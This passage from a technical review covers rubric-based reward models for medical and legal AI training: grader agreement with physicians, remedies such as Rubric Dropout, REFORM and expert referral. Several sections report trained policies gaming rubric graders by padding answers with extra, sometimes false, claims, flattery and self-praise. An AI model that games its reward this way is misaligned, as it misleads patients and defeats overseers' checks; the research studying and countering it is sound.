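A reference answer alone added 7.8 points, and converting it into a rubric added another 4.2. Model-written rubrics did about as well as the physicians' rubrics once the models had a good answer to work from. That makes the method much cheaper, though someone still has to supply that answer.

When Gunjal and colleagues removed the model-written safety criteria, which described mistakes to avoid, the score stayed at 37.2%. They suggest that writing useful criteria of this kind takes human expertise, because the writer has to foresee what will go wrong.

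### How closely the grader matches physicians

HealthBench's standard grader, GPT-4.1, has a macro-F1 of 0.709 against physicians' marks. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) argues that this score is limited mostly by disagreement among the physicians, which it puts at about 22.5%, because a grader cannot match all of them when they disagree. A smaller comparison in *JHealthBench-L* (2026) supports most of that argument. On 52 HealthBench cases, graders scored between 0.667 and 0.674, close to but somewhat below the physicians' agreement with one another, which was 0.728.

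Agreement on the listed criteria cannot reveal faults that no criterion mentions. An answer that invents a drug interaction can still meet every item in the bicarbonate rubric and lose no points. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) added errors to medical answers, graded them again, and identified such hallucinations as a blind spot of rubric grading.

### Policies that exploit rubrics

Training rewards a policy for exploiting both the grader's mistakes and the rubric's omissions. To separate the two, Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science rubrics with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models then marked the same answers. On medical answers, the weak grader agreed with the panel on 82.9% of criteria and the stronger one on 92.1%.

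Every 25 steps, the team measured the share of the grader's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow. Both graders made the same kinds of mistakes. A grader might credit a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part, such as giving the 150 units without the four-hour period. It might also credit a claim that the answer only implied, or accept a related statement on the same topic.

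A stronger grader did not solve the second problem. Judges who had the rubric preferred the trained policy's answers, while judges without it preferred those of the model before training. The trained answers were more complete, but the judges found them less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Most criteria reward an answer for including something, so a policy can raise its score by adding claims, some of them false. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and padding as other typical exploits.

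Several partial remedies exist. *Rubric Dropout* removes a random 30% to 50% of the rubric's criteria at each training step, so that no single trick works every time. Late in training, this raised scores from an independent judge by up to 3 points in medicine and 7 in science. It slowed the decline in scores but did not stop it. On science questions, the 8-billion-parameter policy's score fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria removed, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training starts, which complements dropout.

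Mahmoud and colleagues also found a stopping signal that needs no outside judge. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compare how probable those answers are with and without the rubric. The two probabilities converge as the policy learns to meet the rubric without seeing it. In all four runs, they were closest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. But the signal measures only progress towards the rubric, so it cannot detect faults that the rubric omits.

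### Searching for misjudged answers

A developer can look for a reward model's mistakes before a policy finds them. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) proposes REFORM, a method that uses the reward model to guide the search for its own errors. A policy trained to write good answers proposes several likely next words, and the search picks one that lowers the reward while keeping the text fluent. The result should be a good answer with a low score. A second policy, trained on reversed preferences, proposes words for bad answers, and the search picks those that raise the reward.

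The team applied this to the 5% of training pairs that the reward model ranked most confidently. They kept the new answers that reversed the correct ranking, added them to the training data with the right labels and retrained the reward model. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, this added 4,253 pairs to the original 42,537. A rival method of data augmentation used 340,296 pairs in total.

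The retrained models performed better on average with padding, repetition and misspelled harmful words, though slightly worse with capitalised ones. Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. With 512 test pairs per dataset, these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

Both datasets concern general safety, where a language model can usually distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones. REFORM relies on this ability because it labels answers from a good policy as good. In medicine, that policy may give the wrong dose, and REFORM would then train the reward model to score a wrong answer highly. Pathmanathan and Huang note that people could label the discovered answers instead. This may be the better use of the method for specialist work, because experts would spend their limited time on the answers most likely to expose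 an error.

### Automatic checks

A verifiable reward avoids the problem of imperfect preference labels. Gunjal and colleagues point out that such a reward is a special case of a rubric, with a single criterion that a program can test. Programs can check some parts of professional work, but seldom the whole task.

| Task | What a program can check | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a prison sentence | Distance from the actual sentence | Whether the reasoning is lawful |
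| Calculating a drug dose | The number | Whether the patient should take the drug |
| Writing a legal memo | Whether the cited cases exist | Whether they support the argument |
| Analysing a company's accounts | Figures against the filing | Whether the investment advice is sound |
| Replying to a worried patient | Very little | Safety, clarity and tone |

Training only on the part of an answer that can be checked may achieve little. In the *LexReward* experiments on Chinese law, a reward for the correct final answer barely improved the policy, while a learned reward for legal elements helped much more. Checking only the outcome also gives full marks to a correct diagnosis based on an invented blood test. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, cites work in which combining verifiable rewards for closed questions with rubrics for open ones did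 better than using either alone. CLR-voyance makes a different compromise by basing its rubrics on what later happened to the patient.

### Referring uncertain cases to an expert

When no program can check an answer, a judge can refer uncertain cases to a person. The gap between two answers' scores is a poor measure of uncertainty, because standard reward models often give disputed pairs gaps as large as those for clear ones. A rule that refers only pairs with a gap under 1.1 points, where the Bradley–Terry formula gives the favoured answer less than a 75% chance of being preferred, can therefore miss disputed pairs. Models that predict a range of scores measure uncertainty better. With a generative judge, verdicts can be sampled repeatedly, and a four-to-four split among eight of them is a clear reason to refer the pair to a person.

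Referral cannot catch errors that the judge makes confidently, so it needs to be combined with random audits. Random audits by a more reliable model improved the trained policy in the *Rent-Seeking* experiments, but using human experts would take a great deal of their time. Each training step for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano involved 2,048 answers, so referring 1% of them, at an hour each, would take about 20 hours of expert time per step. Referral is far more practical for building a dataset, or for a finished product that handles a few difficult cases a day.

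### Matching the remedy to the cause

| Remedy | Cause it addresses best | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Labels checked with search tools or by experts | Labellers who cannot verify claims, too few expert examples | Cases that depend on a document the judge lacks |
| Reasoning before the verdict | Weak skill at comparing answers | Facts the judge does not know |
| Repeated sampling | Random slips in judgement | Mistakes the judge makes every time |
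| Expert rubrics and reference answers | Missing knowledge and context | Faults that no criterion mentions |
| REFORM | Kinds of answer missing from the training data | Answers that only an expert can label |
| Automatic checks | Missing knowledge, unreliable labels | Qualities that no program can test |
| Referral to an expert | Any cause, if the judge's doubt is visible | Confident errors |

For legal and medical advice, rubrics and reference answers address the two causes of reward models' weakness that have the strongest evidence. They also require the most expert work, because each new question needs its own. Checked preference pairs take a lot of work to produce, but only once, and a reward model trained on them can score answers to any number of prompts. However, it still has to judge answers to a new question using only what it learned in training.

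### Better judges and better policies

Some of these remedies have better evidence than others that they improve the trained policy. The results described here for RM-R1 and the DeepSeek judge are all benchmark accuracies, and DeepSeek's paper left using its judge in reinforcement learning to future work. Skywork's scores are a good guide to best-of-N sampling, where Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between performance and RewardBench 2 scores. In reinforcement learning, the benchmark scores of reasonably good reward models predicted little about the resulting policies.

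REFORM's reward models were no more accurate on ordinary pairs, but policies trained with them gave slightly less harmful answers, according to a Gemini judge. A standard benchmark would not have measured this improvement because it contains few of the odd answers that a policy learns to give during training.

Rubrics have the most direct evidence that they produce better policies in medicine. Gunjal and colleagues trained policies with judges of different sizes, which scored between 0.250 and 0.279 when the judge had a rubric and between 0.220 and 0.254 when it did not. Adding a rubric improved scores about as much as using a much larger judge. The quality of the grader also mattered in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs. The policy trained with the weak grader peaked at 0.293 on HealthBench and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the one trained with the strong grader was still improving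 at 0.316.

Gunjal and colleagues used the same weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, both to train their policies and to score them on HealthBench. Some of their HealthBench gain may therefore come from answers that exploit the grader's mistakes. The improvement on multiple-choice science questions is safer evidence because those questions have fixed answers, but it was much smaller.
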